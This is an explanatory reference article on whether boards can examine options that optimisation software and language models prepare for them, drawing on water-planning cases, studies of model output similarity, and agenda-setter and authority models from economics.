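# Can boards review the options that algorithms give them?

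## What a governing body does when it approves an option

A governing body is a group of people with the legal power to bind an organisation by vote. Examples include company boards, the boards of public regulators, the trustees of charities and universities, and the committees that run city school systems. These bodies approve budgets, building programmes, closures and long-term plans, but they devise very little of what they approve. Staff prepare a proposal, write papers about it and send them to members before the meeting in a bundle called the board pack. Members read the papers, then meet, ask questions and vote.

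Software now does some of the work of preparing options. An optimisation model can search thousands of combinations of projects for the cheapest, a statistical model can rank sites or schools, and a language model can draft the paper that argues for one course over another. The option set is the courses of action that reach the members for one decision, and an option generator is software that produces or narrows that set. An exclusion is a possible option that a fixed condition, a score or a limit on the search removed before any member saw it, and there are many of these. It is an open question whether members can find out how the few options they see were chosen, and what their vote is worth if they cannot.

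Most members of governing bodies do this work part-time. Fama and Jensen (1983) observed in *Separation of Ownership and Control* that outside directors, those who are not also managers of the company, mostly hold senior jobs in other organisations, and that nonprofit board members generally serve without pay. The 777 Norwegian board members whom Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) surveyed for *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* held more than 2,100 seats in total, close to three each. Exceptions include executive directors and the full-time commissioners of some regulators.

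Members also depend on other people for what they know. A company board gets nearly all its information from the managers it oversees, according to DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz in *Using AI in the Boardroom*, a memorandum from the accounting firm PwC. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, say directors know less than managers because they take no part in daily operations, and they think this gap can be severe. Boards cope by asking questions, requesting more material and sometimes hiring an outside adviser.

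### Four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen divided a decision into four steps. Initiation is proposing ways to use resources. Ratification is choosing which proposals to carry out. Implementation is carrying them out. Monitoring is measuring the performance of the people responsible and rewarding them accordingly. The same people usually initiate and implement, so Fama and Jensen grouped those two steps as "decision management". They grouped ratification and monitoring as "decision control", which is the board's job at the top of an organisation.

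Fama and Jensen argued that in a large organisation, the detailed knowledge needed for decisions is spread over many people and hard to pass on, so the people who have it should make the proposals and carry them out. But shareholders bear most of the gains and losses, and managers who bear little of either may act in their own interest. Someone else should therefore choose among the proposals and check the results. This separation of management from control has no benefit in a small firm whose owner runs everything, because the owner has the knowledge and bears the risk. All other organisations, they argued, have some form of board at the top, with power to hire, fire and pay the senior managers and to ratify and monitor their important decisions.

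This argument has a difficulty, because if knowledge is hard to transfer, the board must ratify proposals using only part of what the proposers know. Fama and Jensen recognized this and expected boards to deal with it by drawing on more than one source. Several top managers sit on a company board and can comment on one another's proposals. University trustees, who are mostly donors and not experts in teaching or research, rely on reports from faculty committees and on outside peer review.

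An option generator weakens that arrangement. A finance director can warn the board that the head of sales is too hopeful, because the two work side by side. Far fewer people can explain why a model dropped a particular reservoir or clinic, and they are likely to be analysts well below board level or at a consultancy. The risk also changes. Fama and Jensen worried about managers who serve themselves. A model has no self-interest, but a wrong assumption can pass from initiation to ratification even when everybody acts in good faith. Their theory also covers only private organisations, so it applies to regulators and school committees only by analogy, with taxpayers, pupils or customers in place of shareholders.

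### Where software enters

The plainest case is a model that searches for plans. Thames Water, which supplies London and much of the Thames valley, set out its programme for 2025 to 2075 in Thames Water's *The Overall Best Value Plan* (2024). Planners started from a regional model run that looked for the least-cost plan. Cost was thus the model's objective, the quantity that its users tell it to make as large or as small as possible. They then adjusted the result to take in other goals, such as the environment and customers' preferences. (Where a model combines several goals in one score, a weight is the number that fixes how much each counts against the others.)

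The model also worked under constraints, which are conditions an option must meet to be considered. Thames Water gave its investment model two programmes to choose from for cutting leaks and household water use, "high" and "high plus". It ran "low" and "medium" programmes only as sensitivity tests, because they fell short of government policy and so did not count as feasible. People excluded those programmes before the model chose anything, so a director who asked only about the software would have missed the exclusion.

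Other tools draft the papers that boards read. In October 2024 Alaska's state school board adopted a resolution telling the education department to write a model policy on restricting cellphones. Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024) revealed that the department's draft cited studies that do not exist, and that four of its six references were false. A spokesman had written the text, and the education commissioner had then used generative AI to find sources for it, which the document did not disclose. The commissioner said that she noticed the error and sent members correct citations before the meeting. But Juneau Empire found that the corrected version, which she said the board voted on, still cited a fictitious 2019 study for the claim that phone restrictions were associated with less stress and better results. According to the department's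 account, people had already chosen the option and the software only supplied reasons for it. Some of the reasons the board would have considered were therefore made up.

It is uncertain how common such drafting is. DeNicola and colleagues say management teams already use AI to produce board materials, but they give no figure.

A machine-made summary may now also come between the finished paper and the vote. About 73% of the Norwegians who answered the question had at least experimented with AI in board work. Of those users, 40% used it to pre-read or summarise papers, and only 19% used it for scenario planning. Lang and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound because the respondents volunteered and more than half of them use AI every day. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82% of 104 US public-company directors had used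 generative AI for board work within six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Firms that sell board software helped to run both surveys.

Company secretaries, who assemble the packs, know much less about directors' use of AI. In the survey behind Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), 71% of public-company respondents, mostly secretaries and in-house lawyers, were unsure whether their directors had used AI to prepare for or run meetings. Only 8% reported any expectation that a person should review the output or check its sources. Such checks matter because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, passed on a suggestion that secretaries use AI themselves to condense long papers into clear summaries for directors. If a director then uses AI to summarise that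 summary, a caveat about a key assumption can be lost at either step.

Reviewing options is different from overseeing an organisation's AI products. A bank's directors are supervising a product when they ask whether its credit-scoring system treats applicants fairly. When they vote on a list of branch closures that a model has ranked, they are reviewing an option set, and skill at the first task does not guarantee skill at the second. Larcker and colleagues noted that boards have given far more thought to AI in the company than to AI in their own work. The Alaskan board did both tasks within two days. A notice from the Alaska Department of Education and Early Development (2024) shows that the board heard presentations on generative AI in education on 8 October. The cellphone resolution came before it the next day.

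### Formal approval and deliberation

Formal approval is the vote or resolution that makes a decision binding, regardless of how much thought preceded it. Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against options in a way that could change the outcome. The law attaches its own duties to the vote, but in the ordinary sense of these terms, a governing body can do either with or without the other.

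A hypothetical health board of seven members is choosing a site for a clinic. Software has scored forty sites, and the briefing pack recommends the top one. Members read the summary, ask when the clinic will open and approve the site 7–0. In a second version of the meeting, with the same pack, one member asks whether the scores use rush-hour travel times. They do not, and an analyst reports that the second-ranked site would come first if they did. Members debate this, decide that the top site's lower cost matters more, and approve it 7–0. The minutes of both meetings could contain the same resolution, but only at the second did members ask a question whose answer could have changed their choice of site.

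A unanimous or quick vote doesn't show whether a body deliberated. The regional groups above Thames Water approved the regional plan unanimously. The company's own board approved the company plan after presentations of the analysis between 2021 and 2024 and technical discussions in sub-committees. If the board's final vote was short, its members might have argued at length beforehand, or not at all.

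Regulators have tried to detect the difference by asking for an account of the process. In their *Water resources planning guideline* (2023), the Environment Agency, Natural Resources Wales and Ofwat asked each water company's board to state that the company's plan was the best value and rested on sound evidence, and to describe how the board had "engaged, overseen and scrutinised" every stage. Anglian Water, a company in the east of England, included in its reply a dated list of meetings, three of which were full board meetings held between November 2022 and July 2023. Such a list shows that members had the opportunity to deliberate, but not what they asked or whether any answer could have changed their minds.

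### A test in four parts

No statute or study supplies a ready-made test of whether members have looked behind the options in front of them, so the one used throughout is this reference's own. A governing body has examined an option set if it can:

1. name the assumptions that would change the ranking if they proved wrong;
2. say which options never reached it, and why;
3. say what the preferred option gives up;
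4. send the set back.

Thames Water's plan shows what the answers might look like. Its demand forecast assumes that government measures, such as water labelling and new building rules, will cut household use by 24 litres per person per day by 2050, up from 6 in the draft plan. The company now relies on government action for 29% of the gap between supply and demand that it must close by then. The planners also reran the model with higher household use to see what size of reservoir it would select. A director who knew how much the plan relies on these measures, and what the company would build if they never came, would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the director would need to know that a policy rule, not a comparison of costs, eliminated "low" and "medium".

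The third condition concerns the trade-off, what one goal must lose for another to gain. "High plus" would save 40 million litres more leakage a day than "High", but would cost an extra £2.8 billion by 2050. Neither is better on both cost and leakage, so when only these two are compared, each is undominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The choice between such options cannot be settled by calculation alone. Thames Water judged the extra saving poor value for customers, and its directors could have disputed that judgement. The published plan shows that answers of this kind existed on paper, but not that any particular director could have given them.

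The conditions apply to the body as a whole and require no mathematics, so they should not be too demanding for lay members. A committee or an independent adviser may hold the details, as long as the other members can question them. The conditions may be too weak, though, because a board can examine the set of options without deliberating about them. It could meet all four conditions and then vote by faction. A lively debate also doesn't show that a board has met the conditions, since members can argue for hours over two sites without learning that a rule removed a third.

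The fourth condition can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Water companies in England and Wales must publish a new plan within five years of the last. If the pack arrives in the final month, the board can hardly use its power to send it back. Members have more opportunity to influence the plan before any options exist. In December 2022, the board agenda of SES Water, a company south of London, included adopting a "value framework", a common scale for scoring investments, for its planning software, Copperleaf. The agenda entry does not show how closely members examined the framework, but a board that questions the scale at that stage can still change what the software later ranks first.

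## How an algorithm reduces many possibilities to a few options

Suppose a school district must close three of its twelve schools. There are 220 ways to pick the three, and the school board will probably see two or three of them. An optimisation model can reduce the 220 to those few. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, divides such a model into an objective, constraints and decision variables, which stand for the choices somebody controls. A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint, and optimal if no other feasible plan does better on the objective. Which plan is optimal therefore depends on the objective and constraints that somebody set.

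Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that people make value judgements throughout model-building, even in steps that look purely technical. They did not examine what boards receive. There seems to be no survey of how often board papers disclose these judgements, so any account of a typical board paper is partly guesswork.

### From 220 plans to 14

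The analyst must first define a plan. Here, a plan is a decision to close or keep each school, with exactly three closures. This definition leaves out closing two schools and shrinking a third, or keeping all twelve and selling the district's offices. Laufer and colleagues point out that optimisation takes a set of choices for granted and only compares them. The superintendent might have derived the number three from a savings target, and the analyst then built the model around it. The board paper would have to mention three closures, but it might not explain why two would be too few.

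A list of 220 combinations would fit on a few pages, but larger problems have far too many to list. When San Francisco's school district wanted new start times, researchers wrote algorithms that sifted more than a septillion (a one followed by 24 zeros) possible schedules and found thousands of "reasonable" ones, according to the Darden School of Business, where one of the researchers works. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the researchers' paper on the project, says policymakers need time and knowledge to balance transport costs against a schedule's other effects. No board can weigh thousands of schedules one by one, so somebody has to narrow them further.

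The algorithm then applies the constraints. Suppose two of the twelve schools have special-needs units and have to stay open. The district must then choose its three closures from the other ten, which leaves 120 combinations. Requiring the remaining schools to have room for the extra pupils cuts these to 50, and requiring that no child travel more than two extra miles cuts them to 14. Each rule is absolute, so the algorithm rejects a plan that sends one child 2.1 miles further, even if it saves twice as much as any other.

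Some constraints in a model describe physical limits and others express policies, and the two can look alike. *School network reorganization under educational and spatial constraints* (2026), which proposes a model for merging schools, limits every merged school to 1,500 students. That limit is at least partly a view about how big a school should be, because a single figure for every school can't be a measurement of each building's capacity.

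The form of a rule also affects which options remain. The model in *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) lets users pick the objectives, but it always enforces limits on travel and school capacity and keeps each school's zone in one piece. It limits any increase in travel to a proportion of the child's present journey. If the limit were 50%, a child who lives one mile from school could face an extra half-mile, and a child who lives six miles away could face an extra three. The researchers acknowledge that such an increase may be hard to accept when the journey is already long, and note that the limit could be absolute instead.

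Staff may also have relaxed some rules before the board sees any options. According to *Optimization Meets Participation*, a study of school zoning, often no feasible plan meets all the ideal rules. People then have to choose which rules to relax, and they may disagree. Senior staff are likely to set the policies at this step, while analysts set the exact thresholds. A board paper will probably list the main rules, but it is less likely to show how many plans each rule removed or which rules staff relaxed.

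### Scoring the plans that remain

The model then needs a number for each goal, so the district scores each plan from 0 to 10 on savings and on access, meaning how easily children can get to school. Analysts usually decide how to measure access, and they have to work with the data they can get. The average distance to school can look good even if a few children have a very long trip, and a different measure might reverse the order of two plans. A board paper would normally include the scores but might leave the definitions to an appendix.

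Other plans dominate 11 of the 14 feasible plans, which leaves three. Plan A scores 10 for savings and 2 for access. Plan B scores 5.5 on both. Plan C scores 2 for savings and 10 for access.

The model ranks these plans by a weighted sum of their two scores, with a weight of *w*, a number from 0 to 1, on savings and 1 − *w* on access. Plan A's total is 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 8*w*. Plan C's total is 2*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 − 8*w*. Plan B's total is 5.5 at any weight, because both its scores are 5.5.

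| Weight on savings (*w*) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Top plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | C |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.5 | 8 | C |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | A and C tie |
| 0.75 | 8 | 5.5 | 4 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | A |

Plan B never comes first, because A scores at least 6 when *w* is 0.5 or more, and C does when *w* is 0.5 or less. Software that returns only the top-scoring plan will therefore never offer B, even though neither A nor C is better than B on both goals. A board might well prefer B, since it avoids a very bad result for either savings or access.

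Finance staff or consultants may propose the weights, though a board can set them in advance, as SES Water's board had the chance to do with its scoring framework. A thorough board paper will list the weights, but a member who reads them will not learn from them that B exists.

### Why weights miss a balanced plan

A graph with savings along the bottom and access up the side shows why. The weights set the angle of a straight ruler on the graph. As the ruler slides outwards from the corner where both scores are zero, the last plan it touches is the winner. The line from A to C passes through the point (6, 6), and B lies between that line and the corner, so at every angle the ruler passes B before it reaches the last plan.

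Mathematicians call an undominated plan "unsupported" if no set of weights makes it the best, as *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) explains. Every undominated plan is the best under some set of weights if the results satisfy a condition called convexity, which *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states formally. Roughly, convexity requires that for any blend of two achievable results, some plan does at least as well. The district can't close half a school, but if it could carry out half of plan A and half of plan C, it would score 6 on both goals and would not need plan B.

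Many board decisions have this all-or-nothing form, such as whether to build a reservoir. In such cases, a weighted sum finds only the supported plans, according to *ParetoChat* (2026). *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that most of the undominated solutions to a whole-number problem may be unsupported.

A compromise can win if its scores are high enough. If B scored 6.5 on both goals, it would come first for any *w* between about 0.44 and 0.56. The result also depends on the scoring formula. Adding weighted points treats the tenth point of savings as worth as much as the first. If the district took the square root of each score, so that extra points counted for less, B would win at equal weights even with its original scores, with 2.35 against 2.29 for A and C. Other search methods can also find B without changing the scores.

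### Searching and making a shortlist

A computer can total 14 scores instantly, but with a septillion schedules the software has to take shortcuts or stop after a set time, and its answer may not be the best one. Laufer and colleagues warn that people who use an approximate method without reporting how far it can fall short may unknowingly end up with a poor plan. Analysts and software suppliers choose these shortcuts, and a board paper would rarely have room to describe them.

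Some programs keep several high-scoring plans and remove near-duplicates. The order of these two steps can determine whether the board sees B. Suppose *w* is 0.6, so that A scores 6.8, B 5.5 and C 5.2. Two of the dominated plans are small variations on A and score 6.64 and 6.5. The other nine score below 5. If the program keeps the best three plans and then removes near-duplicates, only A is left. If it removes near-duplicates first and then keeps the best three, the board gets A, B and C. An analyst or a supplier chose that order, possibly years earlier, and the board paper is unlikely to mention it.

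Finally, somebody writes the board paper, picks the plans to describe and usually recommends one. Whoever sets the options therefore has some power over the result. Members see the shortlist but may not see the longer list it came from.

### Options written by a language model

A language model does not need a list of feasible plans. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step engineers call "sampling", then adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

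The prompt, the training data and the sampling settings all affect which options come out. Staff write the prompt, and if they ask for "the best three schools to close", they have already assumed that three will close. The model learns its probabilities from text the supplier chooses, so ideas that are common in that text are more likely to appear in its answers. Suppliers usually also train the model on ratings of its answers and set default rules for sampling. One common rule keeps only the most likely words, up to a combined probability of, say, 90%, and excludes all others at that point in the answer. The Alaskan cellphone draft did not disclose that staff had used AI. Other board papers may disclose this, but they would rarely include the prompt.

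When people use the model also matters. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes a randomised trial with 305 MBA students. Students generated more alternatives with help from a language model, but a longer list is not proof of a better search. When students had this help while still defining the problem, their alternatives had less strategic focus. This did not happen when they used the model only to generate and evaluate ideas. The researchers suggest that the model's version of the problem anchored the students' later search.

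An optimisation model can record that a plan failed the travel rule. A language model that proposes closing schools 2, 5 and 9 has not necessarily checked and rejected the other 219 combinations, so it has no explicit list of exclusions. Staff can ask what it left out, but it will generate a new answer rather than retrieve a record. Some models partly address this by writing out intermediate working, which may mention options that the final answer omits. Some can also write and run an optimisation program, whose constraints an analyst could read.

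The same process produces the model's reasons. If staff ask why the model recommended plan A, it generates a likely continuation of the conversation, which is not guaranteed to match the calculations that led to plan A. The reasons may still be good, and a board can judge them as arguments, but they are weak evidence of why the model recommended the plan. This follows from how the models work, but it does not show how often the stated reasons differ from the actual causes.

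Tests on business problems suggest that a model's advice can depend less on the details of a case than it appears to. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reported on research led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers ran seven models through 15,000 simulations and scenarios in which each had to choose between two strategies, such as automating jobs or using technology to help the people who do them. The models usually favored the same strategy, although the researchers had expected the choices to vary with the details of each situation. In many cases the preference persisted when researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. A shared preference might still be right for most companies, but a board that reads a paper about its own circumstances could be getting advice that the model would have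 given to almost anyone.

### How similar the suggestions are

Asking a second model may give staff few options that the first missed, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored the similarity between answers. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page, two versions of the Qwen model returned the same nine words.

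Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request resemble each other simply because they share a topic. They picked pairs of responses from the original study that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so a shared topic explained only part of the effect. But the original study had no human answers for comparison, and people might also have tended to describe time as a river.

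Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with people's in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, a workshop paper. They ran 390 prompts in 13 languages through 23 models that anyone can download, again with 50 answers per model, and used about three human answers to each prompt. Average similarity was 0.857 within one model, 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. A simple count of shared character sequences also showed that one model's answers were more alike than different people's, even after the researchers cut all answers to the same maximum length. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person. In Basque, however, people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

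Texts can share wording and still propose different options, so studies that compare the content of arguments are more useful here. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,039 essays by invited writers, from 195 *New York Times* debates, with five leading models' answers to the same questions. Another model extracted the main argument of each essay and answer and judged which ones overlapped. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did.

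The human figure may be high for a board's purposes, because editors who commission a debate presumably look for people who disagree, while a district's planning staff might think much more alike. The models also did better when the researchers explicitly asked for diverse essays. A typical model then covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of those that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made.

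Asking a model for originality may also add fewer new ideas than it seems to. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to write as a startling poet, the answers scored higher on the researchers' measures of variety, but the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

Models may also favour certain kinds of option. *DOCKET* (2026) compared public comments on 558 US rulemaking files with comments written by gpt-5-mini. Of the model's claims, 85.9% were requests to modify the rule and 5.1% opposed it, compared with 43.8% and 30.4% of human claims. If the same pattern held in a school district, a model would suggest many ways to adjust a closure programme and seldom suggest abandoning it. This is an extrapolation, since people who comment on regulations often have a stake in them and the study tested only one model with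 a plain prompt.

A second model may also be unreliable for judging the first one's list. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, and all of them tended to favor essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, though one of the differences could have been due to chance. The first model could therefore leave an unusual option off the list, and the second could rank it low if it were included.

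### Checking an option and noticing a missing one

Suppose an algorithm leaves plan B out of a school district's board pack, which contains only plans A and C. Members can ask whether A's savings include the cost of extra buses, visit the schools, or have an accountant redo the sums. Even if all of these checks come out well, B will still be missing, and a member can notice this only by thinking of a plan that the pack doesn't mention.

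A lay member can do this in general terms, because it takes no mathematics to ask whether there is a plan between A and C. The answer depends on how the analyst looks for one. The obvious approach is to change the weights and run the model again, but this returns A or C every time. The analyst could then tell the board, in good faith, that there is no middle plan.

Some missing options are easier to recover than others. If the travel rule removed a plan, an analyst can relax the rule and see which plans return. If the scoring hid a plan, the analyst can list all the undominated plans. But closing only two schools never counted as a plan, so rerunning the same model won't produce it. With a language model, there may be no rule to relax, and asking again tends to produce similar suggestions.

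Kim and colleagues could count the arguments that the models had missed only because they had a large set of human essays for comparison. A board seldom has a second set of options to compare. The study also did not measure whether readers would have noticed the missing arguments, and there seem to be no experiments on whether board members spot a missing option. The models were most likely to miss arguments that only one person had made, so a member with unusual local knowledge may be the best source of options missing from the pack. In the district, that could be someone who knows that two of the schools are next to each other and could share a head teacher and a kitchen without either closing.

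## What formal models say about approving someone else's options

A governing body can't vote for a plan that nobody shows it. In political scientists' mathematical models, how much the body loses as a result depends on what the proposer wants and on what happens if members vote no. Economists have modelled the related choice of whether to examine a proposal or simply trust the people who made it. Most of these models are about human proposers, such as officials and managers, so whether they apply to software needs separate checking.

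### One proposal and a fallback

The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which is about votes on local spending. An "agenda setter" makes one proposal and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get a fallback, which might be last year's budget or no budget at all. The setter cannot change the rule that determines the fallback.

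Suppose a school board is voting on a repairs budget and would most like to spend $50 million. If it rejects the superintendent's proposal, last year's $20 million carries over. The board dislikes overspending and underspending equally. Since the fallback is $30 million below its ideal, it will accept anything up to $30 million above, or $80 million. A superintendent who wants $90 million and knows this limit will propose $80 million and win the vote. (At exactly $80 million the board is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters say yes.)

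Approving $80 million leaves the board no better off than voting no and getting $20 million, because both are equally far from its ideal of $50 million. If a member could also put $50 million on the ballot, the board would choose it. The superintendent has power because there is no rival proposal, and the board can't hold out for $50 million if nobody will ever offer it.

A worse fallback gives the proposer more power. If the fallback were $40 million, the board would accept no more than $60 million. If it were $10 million, the board would accept $90 million, the amount the superintendent most wants. Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one, although the best size for the new bridge under a standard cost-benefit analysis is the same either way. Members should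 therefore check a board pack's account of what would happen if they voted no as carefully as they check the proposal, because an exaggerated account would raise the amount they are willing to accept.

Members of a real board also disagree. Suppose seven members have ideal budgets of $30, $40, $45, $50, $55, $60 and $70 million, and the fallback is again $20 million. The four who want $50 million or more will accept $80 million, so it passes 4–3. But six of the seven would prefer $50 million to $80 million, and six would prefer it to $20 million. A majority for a proposal is therefore weak evidence of how it would have done against options that members never saw.

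When the agenda is open and members can vote on many options, each option may lose to another, and the voting can cycle without reaching a decision. A single proposal with a fallback always produces a decision and takes less effort. Romer and Rosenthal did not conclude that an open agenda is always better.

### What the proposer knows and reveals

The superintendent in this example knows exactly how much the board will accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that this is the worst case for the approver, because the proposer can offer exactly the amount that makes approval no better than the fallback. This complicates the case for setting goals early. A board that tells analysts its goals will benefit if they search on its behalf, but if they have other aims, they can use those goals to work out how much the board will accept.

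A proposer who is less sure what the board would veto may offer it more choice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) models this uncertainty. Under some conditions, roughly when a veto is a serious risk, the proposer does best by offering everything between the fallback and its own favourite. In that case, the superintendent would let the board pick any budget from $20 million to $90 million, and the board would pick $50 million. The paper also finds that proposers offer less choice when they expect the approver to share their preferences. So a short list of options may mean only that staff expected the board to agree with them.

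The proposer may also control what the board learns. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) assumed that the approver doesn't know which option is best for it, and that the proposer decides what evidence to produce. Suppose a survey of the buildings would show that the right budget is either $30 million or $70 million, and both are equally likely. Without the survey, the board would base its decision on the average, $50 million, and approve $80 million. With the survey, it would approve either $40 million or $90 million, which averages $65 million, so the superintendent does better by not commissioning the survey.

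The incentive reverses if the right budget is equally likely to be zero or $60 million. Without a survey, the board would go by the average of $30 million and approve only $40 million. With a survey, the superintendent would get $90 million half the time and the $20 million fallback otherwise, an average of $55 million. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* finds a similar pattern more generally. A proposer reveals nothing if the approver is sure to want more than the fallback, but may gain by revealing some evidence if the approver might want less. So even when everything in a board pack is accurate, the choice of what to investigate can still favour the proposer.

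Rejecting a proposal also gives less protection if the proposer can keep making new ones. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter that makes a series of proposals, adjusting each one to whatever the earlier votes have left in place. Under a condition that holds in many problems of dividing resources, the setter always gets its favourite outcome, even when the voters look ahead.

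### Formal and real authority

In all these models, members vote knowing what the proposal contains. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked what happens when the person with the right to decide knows too little to use it. They called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". One of their examples is a board of directors and its managers.

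In their model, several projects look alike at first. At least one would do serious harm, so nobody wants to pick blindly. The board can put effort into learning what each project is worth, and it succeeds with probability *E*. The managers succeed with probability *e*. An informed board picks its favourite project, which is worth *B* to it. If only the managers are informed, they recommend their own favourite and the board approves it. Their interests agree with the board's with probability *a*, and in the simplest version, a project that suits only the managers is worth nothing to the board. If nobody is informed, nothing goes ahead. The board's expected benefit, before the cost of becoming informed, is

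*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*.

Suppose *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.8. There are then four possible results:

| What happens | Probability | Benefit to the board |
|---|---|---|
| The board is informed and picks for itself | 20% | *B* |
| The board approves the managers' choice, and interests agree | 57.6% | *B* |
| The board approves the managers' choice, and interests differ | 14.4% | 0 |
| Nobody is informed and nothing goes ahead | 8% | 0 |

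The managers' choice stands in 72% of cases, so they have most of the real authority although the board has all the formal authority. The board still gets 0.776*B*. If it worked harder and raised *E* to 0.5, it would get 0.86*B*. That gain of 0.084*B* might well not justify the extra work for part-time members with a long board pack to read and several other decisions to make.

Aghion and Tirole showed that closer inspection can also discourage managers, who search less hard for good projects if they expect the board to overrule them. If raising *E* to 0.5 made *e* drop from 0.9 to 0.6, the board would get only 0.74*B*, less than it got by inspecting less. This effect is the best theoretical case for ratifying proposals without inspecting them, which can be a sensible use of the board's time when its interests and the managers' usually agree.

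If *a* is only 0.2, the managers' choice still stands in 72% of cases and the minutes might look the same, but the board's benefit drops to 0.344*B*. Raising *E* to 0.5 would add 0.246*B*, almost three times as much as before. That would be a good reason for the board to inspect more closely, but a board that still believed *a* was 0.8 would carry on approving.

The case for approval also depends on how bad a mismatch can be. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that an uninformed board always approves in their model because the managers' favourite never leaves it worse off. Suppose instead that the board loses 3*B* from a mismatched project. Approving blindly would then gain it 0.2*B* on average if *a* were 0.8 but lose it 0.2*B* if *a* were 0.7, and few boards could tell these two values apart.

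Aghion and Tirole noted that if managers can prove what they know, an uninformed board can withhold approval until they show that the proposal isn't harmful. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar standard for research teams, treating human approval of an AI's recommendation as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks and override it. Board members could also consult an independent adviser whose interests they know better than the managers'. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who are unsure what the agenda setter wants but may have credible endorsements to guide them, and the adviser could play a similar role.

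Aghion and Tirole also found that overload and urgency shift real authority towards managers, because a board with little time will make only a cursory check. They remarked that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Sharing responsibility may have the same effect, because each of several co-owners gets only part of the benefit of studying a proposal and may leave the work to the others. But sharing doesn't always shift authority to managers, because several people who each do a little checking may together find more than a single person would.

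### Replacing the proposer with software

Software that searches for plans could give a $90 million plan the highest score, even without a built-in preference for spending, if its objective counts the benefits of repairs but leaves out half the costs. The highest-scoring plan then corresponds to the proposer's preferred budget in Romer and Rosenthal's model, and *a* corresponds to how often an informed body would choose that plan.

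Software that doesn't account for the vote will do worse than the superintendent at getting a plan approved. It will return $90 million, which the board will reject because $20 million is closer to its ideal. To avoid a rejection, staff may then add a constraint that the plan must be acceptable to the board, and the software will return $80 million. Romer and Rosenthal wrote the agenda setter's problem in this form, as finding the largest budget that at least half the voters will approve. So staff can recreate the agenda setter's strategy without intending to manipulate anyone.

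A mismatch between a model's objective and the board's goals may be harder to notice than a manager's self-interest. Directors can guess that a division head wants a bigger division, but with software they have to examine how someone turned a goal into numbers. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that such choices have consequences well before the final decision. A system's stand-in for need or merit helps determine which possibilities an institution considers at all. The same mismatch could recur each time staff use the model. A board that has seen ten good results from one model may be right to trust it with a similar eleventh decision, but those results are weaker evidence if the new decision involves a goal that the objective omits.

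Another part of the theory fits software badly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers who have learned nothing admit it and recommend doing nothing, because a blind choice might be disastrous. An optimisation model with poor data will normally still return a plan, and a language model will usually still write a recommendation. If the board has a 20% chance of being informed (*E* = 0.2) and the proposer has a 90% chance (*e* = 0.9), neither is informed in 8% of cases. If *e* were really 0.5, the share would rise to 40%, and in these cases the board could be approving a proposal with no knowledge behind it.

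Managers may not know which options a system has excluded. Park (2026) argued in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. Suppliers train commercial language models towards values such as safety and honesty, and Park treats this training as a limit on what the models can recommend. An organisation can change its prompts but can't see or change the supplier's training.

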